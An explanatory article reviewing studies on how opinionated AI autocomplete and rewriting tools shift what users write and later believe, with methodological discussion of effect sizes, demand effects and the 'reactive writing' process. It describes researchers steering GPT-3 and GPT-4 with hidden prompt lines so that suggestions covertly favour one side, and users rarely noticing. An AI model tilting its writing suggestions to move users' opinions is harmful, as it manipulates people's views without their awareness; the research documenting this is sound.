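# How biased AI writing assistance can change what its users think

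## What does it mean for AI text to blend with a person's own writing?

AI writing assistance is software that puts words from a language model into a text while a person is still writing it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces likely continuations or rewrites. Writing assistance is built into email programs, word processors and phone keyboards, so many people come across it without looking for it. Three billion people use Gmail, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. In that announcement, Google began opening Help Me Write, its tool for drafting and polishing emails, to users without a subscription.

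AI text blends with a person's own writing when the two appear together with nothing to show which words came from the language model. This matters because a model can favour one side of an issue, and its words then appear under the person's name. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that people who wrote with such a model leaned towards its side both in their texts and in the opinions they reported afterwards.

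### How a prediction becomes a suggestion

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses everything typed so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next one.

*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes people's sentences. With almost every keystroke, the software sends the model the unfinished email, its subject line, the message it answers, the date and the user's region. The system extends several possible continuations one word at a time, keeps the most probable and stops at the end of a sentence or at a length limit. It shows the best one only if its probability, adjusted for length, is above a threshold. Nine in ten requests must finish within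 60 milliseconds, because a response stops feeling instantaneous at around a tenth of a second.

An inline suggestion is text that appears at the cursor, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. In Gmail, grey words appear after the cursor, and pressing Tab adds them to the email "as if they were your own", as Popular Science's *Gmail now finishes your sentences, and the results are better than expected* puts it. In the research editor used in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), accepted words turn black and stay as editable as the rest of the draft, so the page no longer shows which words came from the AI. Researchers can still find out, but only because their editors log what people type and what they accept.

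Experimental assistants follow the same pattern at a slower pace. In the one that Jakesch and colleagues built, a typing pause of 750 milliseconds triggers a request for a suggestion, and text begins to appear about a second and a half after the writer stops. The suggestion is at least two sentences long and appears letter by letter, with small random delays that imitate a co-writer typing. Pressing Tab accepts one word at a time. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) note in *Reactive Writers*, an analysis of the logs from that experiment, that the suggestion disappears if the writer starts typing again.

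An autocomplete tool for writing no longer needs a special model. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a general chat model from OpenAI, a few lines of instructions to behave as an autocomplete and keep its suggestions to ten words. Their 149 participants saw 21,557 suggestions and accepted 1,060, just under 5%. But a low acceptance rate can go with a lot of machine text. Among participants who wrote with the tool and got no extra information about it, the model supplied on average 36% of the finished essay.

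### What remains for the writer to do

The smallest unit of blending is a single word. A phone keyboard displays up to three likely next words, and the writer taps one or types something else. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) treats writing with such a keyboard as a long series of quick decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The writer still decides what to say and how to build the sentence, but one suggested word can add content, as when the keyboard offers "he" or "she" after a sentence about a doctor.

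Phrase and sentence suggestions supply more of the wording and sometimes the point itself. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to play legislators' staff and answer three emails from constituents with no help, with sentence suggestions on request, or with a complete draft from the model. People with sentence suggestions still had to plan their reply, decide where to ask for help and choose among five suggestions. About 51% of their final text came from the model, and they saved almost no time (15.8 minutes against 16.4 without help). People who received complete drafts mainly edited them and finished in 8.5 minutes. The model supplied 76% of their text, and in 31 of 120 cases they accepted the draft unchanged.

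Gmail's older Smart Reply picked short answers, once per message, from a list that people had vetted. The newer version uses the context of the conversation to draft a response in the user's own style. The user only has to choose an answer, edit it if necessary and approve it.

In rewriting, the model turns a person's draft, notes or stated position into a new version for the person to approve. Gmail's Help Me Write can formalize, elaborate or shorten a text and polish a message the user has already written, according to MacRumors' *Gmail Users Can Now Use These Three AI Features Without Paying* (2026). Since July 2026, a Gmail user can also type an instruction, such as a request to add a deadline, and the draft changes on the spot (Google, 2026). Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026) reports that the tool now also adapts to the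 style of the user's past emails. This makes it even harder to tell the model's words from the user's.

The amount a person contributes to a rewrite varies widely. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave models either a writer's full paragraph, a few bullet points, or only a number from 0 to 100 for how far the writer agreed with a political proposition. The model returned a paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. A writer who supplies only a number gets every reason from the model, and then has to notice what is wrong with a finished argument instead of working one out.

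*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes an "amplification ratio" that can be used to compare these tools. It is the information in the system's output divided by the information in the user's input, so accepting a whole paragraph with one click gives a very high ratio. The ratio is useful for measuring how much the system adds, but it doesn't show which view the added text favors, and a single "unfortunately" can reverse a sentence's stance.

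A chatbot's answer appears in its own window or panel, and the user has to copy anything useful into their own writing. Gmail offers both suggestions inside the draft and a separate side panel, which Google describes in *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Once a user pastes a chatbot's text into a document, it blends with their writing as an inline suggestion would. In practice, people copy a great deal. Writing makes up 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of those writing requests concern text that already exists, according to a summary of usage research from Harvard.

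### Bias and latent persuasion

Bias here means that a model's output systematically favours some views, topics, tones or groups over others, whether or not anyone intended it. A biased suggestion need not be false or unreasonable, because the bias lies in the pattern across many suggestions. A single user sees only a few of them.

Researchers sometimes deliberately set up a writing assistant to favour one side of an issue, which is called an opinionated assistant. Jakesch and colleagues made theirs by adding a hidden line before the participant's text, with a request to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. That alone was too weak, because the model's continuations followed participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden line just before the last sentence. Raters then judged 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions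 to be on the intended side, but only 62% of those that completed a sentence the participant had begun.

Writing suggestions can also be biased by accident. When Google's engineers typed that they were meeting an investor, Smart Compose suggested "Did you want to meet him"; for a nurse, it suggested "her". Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. Suggestions can also be biased in tone. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) trained a phrase predictor on restaurant reviews, with equal numbers from each star rating so that praise would not dominate. Its predictions still leaned positive. At the start of sentences, raters found 164 of 263 predicted phrases more positive than what the reviewer had written. Single-word predictions showed no clear lean.

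Jakesch and colleagues call the resulting influence latent persuasion, which works by making some views easier to express than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which someone writes a message to convince an audience, latent persuasion doesn't require anyone to intend it, because a model can favor some views by accident. The views it favors can also vary between users and contexts. The idea extends earlier research on defaults, which showed that people tend to take the most convenient option. It describes how writers are influenced but doesn't specify what happens in their minds.

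### The letter, the writer and the reader

Suppose Nadia writes to her town council about a plan to close her street to cars. She has no firm view; she would like less noise but worries about deliveries. Her AI writing assistant is biased towards closure, and whenever she pauses, it suggests another reason for it. She accepts two of these suggestions and leaves out her worry about deliveries.

Her letter now argues firmly for closing the street. This is the letter's expressed opinion, meaning the position that readers or raters judge it to take. Nadia's attitude is the position she reports when someone asks her separately, say on a scale from 1 to 5. She may answer 4 where she would have answered 3 without the assistant, or she may still answer 3, which would mean the assistant changed the letter's position but not hers. A council clerk who reads the letter pictures a confident, well-educated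 campaigner. This reader's impression of Nadia can be wrong even if the letter states her position exactly.

Each outcome needs its own measurement. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 judges label the posts sentence by sentence, and surveyed the writers about their attitudes. They separated the main survey question from the writing task so that participants would feel less pressure to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. Röttger and colleagues recruited separate readers, who rated paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI and guessed traits such as the writer's confidence, education and income.

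### Reading the numbers

Nobody can observe what Nadia would have answered without the assistant. Comparing people who accept many suggestions with people who accept few does not help much, since people who already agree with a suggestion are more likely to accept it. Experimenters therefore assign the writing tools at random. In a large enough sample, the groups then start out with roughly similar views, and a later difference between them suggests that the tool caused it. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the control group wrote with no assistant, so comparing it with an assisted group mixes the effect of the assistant's tilt with the effect of having any assistant. Comparing two groups whose assistants tilt in opposite directions isolates the effect of the tilt.

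The effect size d expresses a difference between two groups in units of how much people vary anyway. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If assisted writers average 3.3 on Nadia's scale, the control group averages 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.3. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen assisted writer would score above a randomly chosen control writer about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ. In the social media experiment, assisted writers' posts differed from the control group's by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so d was 0.5. Jakesch and colleagues call that large, though psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

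Odds ratios suit outcomes that either happen or don't. Suppose 40 of 100 assisted writers mention air quality, compared with 20 of 100 in the control group. The odds are 40 to 60 (0.67) and 20 to 80 (0.25), and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, even though only twice as many assisted writers mention air quality. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of percentages, and the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common.

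### Restaurant reviews, 2018

Arnold and colleagues ran an early test of whether bias in predictive text carries over into what people write. Each of the 38 participants named four restaurants they had visited, two above average and two below, and gave each restaurant a star rating. They then reviewed all four on their own phones, using a keyboard that suggested words and phrases. The keyboard favoured phrases typical of five-star reviews for two of the reviews and phrases typical of one-star reviews for the other two. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as advice on what to write.

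Raters scored every sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22 and those written with the negative keyboard averaged 0.98, a d of roughly 0.37. This gap was about three-quarters of the difference associated with an extra star for the restaurant. Negative content did not differ detectably, because the underlying predictor leaned positive and even the "negative" keyboard's suggestions were slightly positive on average. The experiment therefore compared strongly positive suggestions with weakly positive ones, and it had no group that wrote without suggestions.

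Participants also rated each restaurant again after reviewing it. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.1 with the negative one, a difference well within what chance could produce. With 38 people, a small real shift could easily have gone undetected, so the study did not establish whether the writers' opinions had changed along with what they wrote.

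## Does writing with a biased assistant change what people think afterwards?

Two studies with just over 4,000 participants in total found that it does, by a modest amount. In both, people who had written with a biased assistant reported views closer to its side than people who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people, compared with 38 in the restaurant study, and groups of about 500 give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.18. Four of the same five researchers then worked on a follow-up with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as first author.

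### Steering the assistant with hidden text

For the 2023 study, the researchers wanted a political topic on which people had mixed but not entrenched views. They took the question "Is social media good for society?" from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on controversial issues. Participants, all US adults paid for the task, saw a mock Reddit page with the question and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned 507 of them to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant biased in favour of social media, and 491 to write with one biased against it.

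The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Jakesch and colleagues biased it by adding two lines of instructions, one above the participant's text and one just before its last sentence. The second line was necessary because GPT-3 tends to continue in the direction a text has already taken. After three sentences about cyberbullying, for example, the most likely fourth sentence is another complaint. The second line moved as the post grew, so there was always an instruction close to the point where the model had to continue. The software removed both lines before anything appeared on the screen.

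The team also tried fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), but the fine-tuned versions kept to the intended side less consistently than a model given two lines of instructions in plain English. Raters placed 86% of the full-sentence suggestions on the intended side and judged another 8% to be balanced, leaving about 6% for everything else. The researchers chose such a strong tilt to find out whether a writing assistant could shift opinions at all.

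### What the participants wrote

The control group was slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

Both numbers come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that works in odds, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to the 57% that "twice as likely" suggests, and the share of critical sentences rose from 38% to about 55%. These are still big changes. The researchers scored whole posts on a scale from −1 to 1. The control group averaged about −0.1, so a shift of 0.29 is enough to turn the average post from mildly critical to mildly favourable.

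Most participants did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. They wrote another 25% jointly with the model, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten had posts that were more than three-quarters machine text.

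The posts also kept their usual structure. People who wrote alone tended to open with two points in favour of social media, continue with two against it and finish on a critical note. Those with the critical assistant also became more negative as they went on, but were more negative than those who wrote alone from the first sentence. Those with the favourable assistant stayed more positive throughout. The gap did not widen from sentence to sentence, as it should have if the suggestions had gradually persuaded people. This is one of the findings that later explanations of the effect have to account for.

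### What they said in the survey

After the writing task, participants took a survey whose central question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, 33% said no and the rest were undecided. Writing with the favourable assistant raised the share who said yes to 45%. With answers converted to a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted them by d = 0.22 relative to the control group, and the critical assistant shifted them by d = 0.19 in the opposite direction.

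Neither estimate is very precise. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.12 standard deviations either way, so the true effects could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.3. But the two assisted groups' answers moved in opposite directions, which would be odd if merely having an assistant had changed people's minds. The groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the only planned difference between them was which side the suggestions favoured.

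The shift in attitudes was less than half as large as the shift in the posts (d = 0.5). Part of this gap may come from the measurements, since one survey answer is a noisier measure of opinion than five or more sentences. Taken at face value, the gap means a biased assistant would change Nadia's letter to the council more than it would change her opinion. Anyone who judged the participants by their posts would have overestimated how much their opinions had changed.

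Dropouts can skew a randomized comparison if the treatment drives certain people away. Someone who dislikes social media might get annoyed with an assistant that keeps praising it and quit, which would make the remaining group look more favourable. In this experiment, 6% of the people who started did not finish. Assuming the dropouts were spread evenly across the groups, even if nobody who quit the favourable assistant would have said yes, their leaving would have raised the share of yes answers only from 35% to about 37%, which is below the 45% observed.

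### Few participants noticed the bias

Jakesch and colleagues then asked survey participants whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's side noticed an imbalance. Among those who disagreed, 30% noticed one, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Only a minority of participants thought the assistant had affected them. About 34% of those who shared its view agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not. Most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable and had expertise. Only 15% of those whose views its suggestions contradicted said it lacked knowledge and expertise.

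These questions are a little imprecise. A reasonable suggestion can still belong to a one-sided series, so a person who agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" may have been thinking mainly of "reasonable." And "inspired or changed" covers both a welcome idea and an unwelcome influence. But a large majority of the participants would have had to misread the questions for the overall result to be wrong. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, gave a reason for the low numbers: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

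### Were people in a hurry?

Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they had a reason to accept suggestions that saved typing. A post full of the assistant's sentences might therefore reflect a wish to finish quickly more than the participant's opinion.

The difference between the assisted groups and the control group was larger among people who wrote quickly. It was 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1 for those who finished their posts in less than 160 seconds, compared with 0.29 for everyone. Among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, it was still 0.20 (d = 0.34).

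This breakdown is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose their own writing speed, the assistant may have changed it, and the breakdown covers only the posts. For attitudes, the more persuasive point is that the survey offered no suggestions. Participants could save effort on a post by accepting a suggested sentence, but answering "yes" to a survey question took no less effort than answering "no".

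### Were people trying to please the researchers?

An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Here, a participant might have noticed that the assistant kept praising social media, concluded that the researchers hoped to see opinions change, and answered accordingly.

Jakesch and colleagues separated the central question from the writing task and also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about people's views on social media or how people use writing assistants. About 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. People who don't notice a bias can hardly adjust their answers to match it, although participants who did adjust theirs might not admit to having noticed.

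In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) directly tested how much participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, at random, the hypothesis. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. When the researchers also offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, they sometimes detected a change, but they still found none on average across the experiments.

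Mummolo and Peterson point out that even participants who want to give researchers the results they are looking for will find it hard, because each participant sees only one version of the experiment and has to work out what the other versions look like and which answer would help. The same was true in the social media study, where nobody with the favourable assistant knew that a critical one existed.

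De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tried to measure the largest distortion that experimenter demand could plausibly cause. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, they deliberately changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks, and their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

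The attitude shifts of 0.22 and 0.19 are larger than 0.13, but not by much, and given their margins of error, the comparison doesn't settle whether demand explains them. Also, none of the tests involved an assistant that shows people one side of an argument while they write. Demand probably doesn't explain the whole shift, but it could explain some of it, and estimating how much would take a study with a different design.

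### Opinions that people only remembered

The researchers did not ask participants in the 2023 study for their views on social media before the writing task, because they worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel committed to it. They asked at the end instead, when participants had to recall what they had believed before the discussion.

People's memory of their earlier opinions is a poor guide to whether those opinions have changed. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked 128 students at the start of a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. They selected students with firm views, and 7 to 11 weeks later had each of them read a text that argued for one side. On a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view, those who read a text against their view moved from an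 average of 2.23 to 4.02. When the researchers asked them to repeat their original answer, they gave an average of 3.58, which is three-quarters of the way from their original opinion to their new one. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost exactly the same proportion.

Something similar seems to have happened in the social media study. Random assignment should have given the groups roughly equal opinions at the start, but the assistants shifted the opinions participants remembered starting with by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants had apparently changed their minds and then remembered holding their new opinion all along.

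This weakens every result that depends on whether a participant originally agreed with the assistant. For instance, Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their view. But some of those people may have started out undecided, accepted many suggestions, moved towards the assistant's view and then remembered it as the view they had held all along. The awareness figures have the same problem because they compare the same two groups.

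The main result does not depend on memory, because it compares groups that the researchers formed at random. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) mathematically analyses the trade-off between asking about people's background views before a treatment and asking afterwards. Asking first can change how people respond to the treatment. Asking afterwards leaves the estimate of the average effect sound, but may bias comparisons between people with different background views. In the paper's example, an experiment in Kenya, participants heard a campaign speech that did or did not mention land. Asking them before the speech how secure their own land rights were might put land on their minds, but if they were asked afterwards, their answers might reflect what the politician had said.

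Researchers can try to avoid this problem by asking long before the experiment, so that people have time to forget the question. Blackwell and colleagues mention that Sheagley and Clifford compared several experiments in which researchers took such measurements either just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. The results were similar either way, although some other studies have found that a question can influence people for weeks.

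### Five more topics in 2026

The social media experiment covered one topic. AIhub reported in 2023 that the team had repeated it with a second topic and again found that the assistants swayed participants. The 2026 study covered five topics and used newer models, and its second experiment measured what participants thought beforehand.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the role of standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an autocomplete based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour standardized testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which participants could accept with the Tab key. Everyone then answered a survey that placed the question about standardized testing among questions on unrelated topics,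 to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". Those who had used the biased autocomplete averaged almost half a point closer to its side than the control group. The average alone doesn't show whether many people shifted slightly or a few shifted a lot. A half-point difference could mean that half of the participants moved by one step, say from "not sure" to the answer next to it, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other.

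If the standard deviation of the answers was between 1 and 1.5 points, half a point corresponds to a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in the 2023 social media study. A better model is only one possible reason for a larger effect, because the topic and the answer scale had also changed. People may have thought less about standardized tests than about social media, and so have been easier to persuade.

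The second experiment had 1,097 participants, each of whom wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers used GPT-4 and gave it a liberal or conservative bias, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the death penalty essays. After a participant typed "In my view," the autocomplete suggested that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

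The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's answer with their earlier one. People who wrote with the biased autocomplete moved towards its side, while the control group did not move. This deals with the main weakness of the 2023 design, because nobody had to remember an old opinion, and people are less likely to feel committed to an answer they gave several weeks ago than to one they gave five minutes ago.

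It also makes the demand explanation less plausible. To please the researchers, a participant would have had to guess which of several survey topics mattered and which way to lean, then remember their own earlier answer well enough to move away from it in that direction. The shift was also no smaller among participants whom the researchers had warned about the bias. These participants might still have wanted to please the researchers, but they would have had to do so by appearing to be swayed by a bias they had been told about.

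The new participants were no better than the earlier ones at noticing the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan adds that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The participants were writing about some of the most familiar disputes in American politics, where one might expect people to recognize a one-sided case.

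The two studies share four authors and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. A flaw in the shared method, such as in how the editor presents suggestions, could affect both results.

### The same arguments as a list

An obvious explanation for the shift is that people learned something. A participant who had never thought about the Eighth Amendment might reasonably change their mind after reading a good argument. If learning fully explained the shift, the writing assistant would matter only as a way of delivering information.

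To check this, the standardized testing experiment had one group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments in favour of testing, then write their essays without autocomplete. Dolan reports that the autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, so the effect depended at least partly on how people came across the arguments.

It is hard to say what made the difference, because the list and the autocomplete differ in several respects. People saw the list once, before writing, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared repeatedly throughout the essay, each fitted to the sentence the person was working on, when the person was looking for something to say. They also offered finished wording. A fairer comparison might show people a new argument at every pause, but in a side panel from which they could not insert it. Without such a group, the result supports the claim that suggestions during writing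 influence people more than reading a list beforehand, but it doesn't separate the influence of timing and repetition from the influence of accepting the words.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a specific mental mechanism. Several older psychological theories predict that people's attitudes will follow what they write, and the list comparison fits more than one of them.

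### People who accepted nothing

In the standardized testing experiment, about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of its words, but Dolan's news coverage reports that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the same pattern across all the topics. Williams-Ceci interpreted this to mean that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough" to shift attitudes.

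That may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers chose at random who would get the autocomplete, but participants decided for themselves, after seeing the suggestions, whether to accept any. The control group has no matching set of people to compare with those who accepted none, because nobody there had suggestions to refuse.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) demonstrates how badly this can distort results. In the experiment, 1,234 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge in Colorado. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Most participants were Democrats, and the extra line reduced support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

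The researchers then looked only at people who, after reading, considered Eid's politics close to their own. In this subgroup, the same line about Trump's endorsement seemed to increase support by 0.26 points. But the line had made Eid look more conservative, so the people who still felt close to Eid after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading it. The apparent increase came from this difference between the two groups, not from the endorsement winning people over.

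The same thing could happen with people who refuse suggestions. Suppose the autocomplete has no effect on anyone, and 30% of people already like standardized tests, know what they want to say and type too steadily to bother with suggestions. Their average opinion is 3.4, and everyone else's is 2.8. The control group contains both kinds of people and averages 2.98. Although nobody changed their mind, a researcher who compared the refusers with the whole control group would find an apparent shift of 0.42 points towards the AI's side, close to the half point in the real study.

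The bias can also run the other way. If people mostly refuse suggestions because they disagree with them, the refusers might start at 2.4 and the others at 3.2, for a control average of 2.96. If the autocomplete then moved the refusers by half a point, they would end up at 2.9, still slightly below the control group, and the comparison would miss the effect. The acceptance figures from 2023 make this second possibility somewhat more likely, since people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. But those figures are based on remembered opinions, and they don't show how people who refuse everything felt about standardized tests.

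The second experiment also recorded participants' opinions several weeks earlier, so a researcher can check whether people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions moved away from their own earlier answers. This comparison accounts for their having started with different opinions from other people. They might still change their minds at a different rate, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The control group's opinions stayed steady, which makes a general drift unlikely but doesn't rule out a drift among people who refused the suggestions.

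A cleaner test would randomly assign some participants to an editor that shows suggestions but doesn't let anyone accept them. The researchers could then compare that whole group with people who wrote alone. Bhat and colleagues instead studied how people deal with suggestions while they write, by interviewing 19 participants and analyzing 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions.

### How long the shift lasts

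Participants in the 2023 experiment wrote their posts and answered the survey in one sitting, and the 2026 study also measured only short-term effects. The two studies show that a writing assistant with a strong, deliberate bias can shift the attitudes people report shortly afterwards. Neither tested whether those people would give the same answers a week later.

Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary and no greater than the shifts that ordinary advertising causes. They still invited participants back to explain the experiment, and 1,469 people read the explanation and got a link to a neutral overview of the arguments about social media. Researchers could not then use this group to measure how long the shift lasted, because the explanation might have undone it.

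The shift in opinion may fade after people finish writing, or it may build up with repeated use. Writing a single five-sentence post takes little time, and people soon hear other arguments. But if someone uses the same biased assistant at work every day, each new text could renew the effect of the last one. In Science News, Naaman raised the possibility of political consequences, noting that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day and affect which candidate people choose, not just their opinion on an issue. Neither study measured whether it does.

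## What happens in the writer's head while suggestions appear?

When suggestions appear at the cursor, many people stop working out what they want to say and start deciding whether they agree with the suggested text. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Their evidence comes from interviews with 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, and from the logs of the 2023 social media experiment.

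### Playing the session back

The interviewees, from the US and UK, did the writing task from that experiment, then immediately joined a 30- to 45-minute video call. The interviewer played back the whole session, showing the text as it grew, the cursor and every suggestion. At moments such as when a suggestion appeared, the interviewer paused the playback to ask what the person had been thinking and planning to write.

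The replay gives people specific moments to recall, but they can still misremember or invent a reason. The interview guide also suggests asking people to compare a sentence with the suggestion before it and say whether it inspired them, which could lead them to see a link that wasn't there. All 19 people had an assistant, so the interviews can't show how often people writing alone also lose a thought halfway through.

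An earlier study with the same first author, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), partly fills these gaps. In it, 14 students and recent graduates in India watched and reviewed two films. They wrote one review alone and the other with suggestions from a model trained on either favourable or unfavourable reviews. They thought aloud while writing, so the researchers heard many of their thoughts as they occurred. But everyone wrote the unassisted review first, so differences between the two reviews could also come from practice, tiredness or the films.

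### Where ideas usually come from

Much research on writing builds on a theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. They divided writing into planning, translating ideas into words, and reviewing (Thomson, 2026, *the process of writing*). Hayes's 2012 version has four mental processes. The proposer comes up with an idea, the translator puts it into words, the transcriber gets the words onto the page, and the evaluator checks what the others produce.

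When Nadia writes her letter about closing her street without suggestions, she searches her memory and recalls the lorry that woke her at six. This gives her the idea that closure would make the mornings quieter. She finds a sentence for it, types it and decides that it sounds too blunt. An inline suggestion gives her both the idea and the wording, so she only has to evaluate them. Bhat and colleagues write that the interviewees went from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

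Even without suggestions, writers don't work in a fixed order. They plan in the middle of sentences and revise before they have written anything down. Suggestions change where the ideas come from. A writer's own memories still get into the text, but often to support a suggested point or object to it.

How much suggestions affect writers depends on what they already have in mind. In the film-review study, people who had both an idea and the words for it were less affected. One ignored a suggestion on a point they had already planned to make, explaining, "I don't want any influence." Another participant accepted a suggestion because "I didn't know where to go after the first sentence." Bhat and colleagues saw writers give up their own wording for the assistant's, but never saw anyone abandon an idea they had already formed. Fourteen people are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern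 could help explain why the posts in the 2023 experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. The assistant may have supplied ideas before people had formed their own.

### Attention capture

People often stop typing to think, so suggestions tend to appear while they are still forming their next idea. Bhat and colleagues call the result attention capture. One interviewee, a trained writer, described pausing to compose a thought and having a sentence appear: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

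Others were glad of the help, since judging a sentence takes less effort than writing one. But judging still takes time. In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone (roughly 249 seconds versus 269).

Comparing 31% with 7.5% exaggerates the loss, because accepting a sentence mainly saves typing, which is only part of writing. The median assisted writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word post. At 40 words a minute, those 28 words would take 42 seconds to type. The median assisted writer finished 24 seconds sooner than the median unassisted one, so assisted writers seem to have spent a little under half of the saved typing time on something else.

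The researchers also measured how long suggestions stayed on the screen, which was 109 to 112 seconds per session. They then used the pauses of people who wrote alone to simulate how long suggestions would have been on their screens, and got 72 seconds. They conclude that assisted writers spent at least the remaining 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions. Assisted writers probably spent some of that time watching the letters appear and pressing Tab for each word. But they may also have read suggestions during pauses they would otherwise have used to think, and the subtraction leaves that out.

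### Agreement-governed inclusion

After reading a suggestion, most interviewees decided whether to keep it by asking themselves whether they agreed with it. Bhat and colleagues call this agreement-governed inclusion. The standard was often low. One person accepted two sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", and another thought of suggestions as "more like a default" that could stay unless there was a reason to remove them.

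Writers can agree with a sentence without having wanted to write it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but the assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, mental health and harassment. The participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong", and the post became more critical than planned. Most people can agree with many statements on both sides of such a question. If they see statements from only one side and accept the ones they agree with, they will accept most of them, and the text will lean toward that side.

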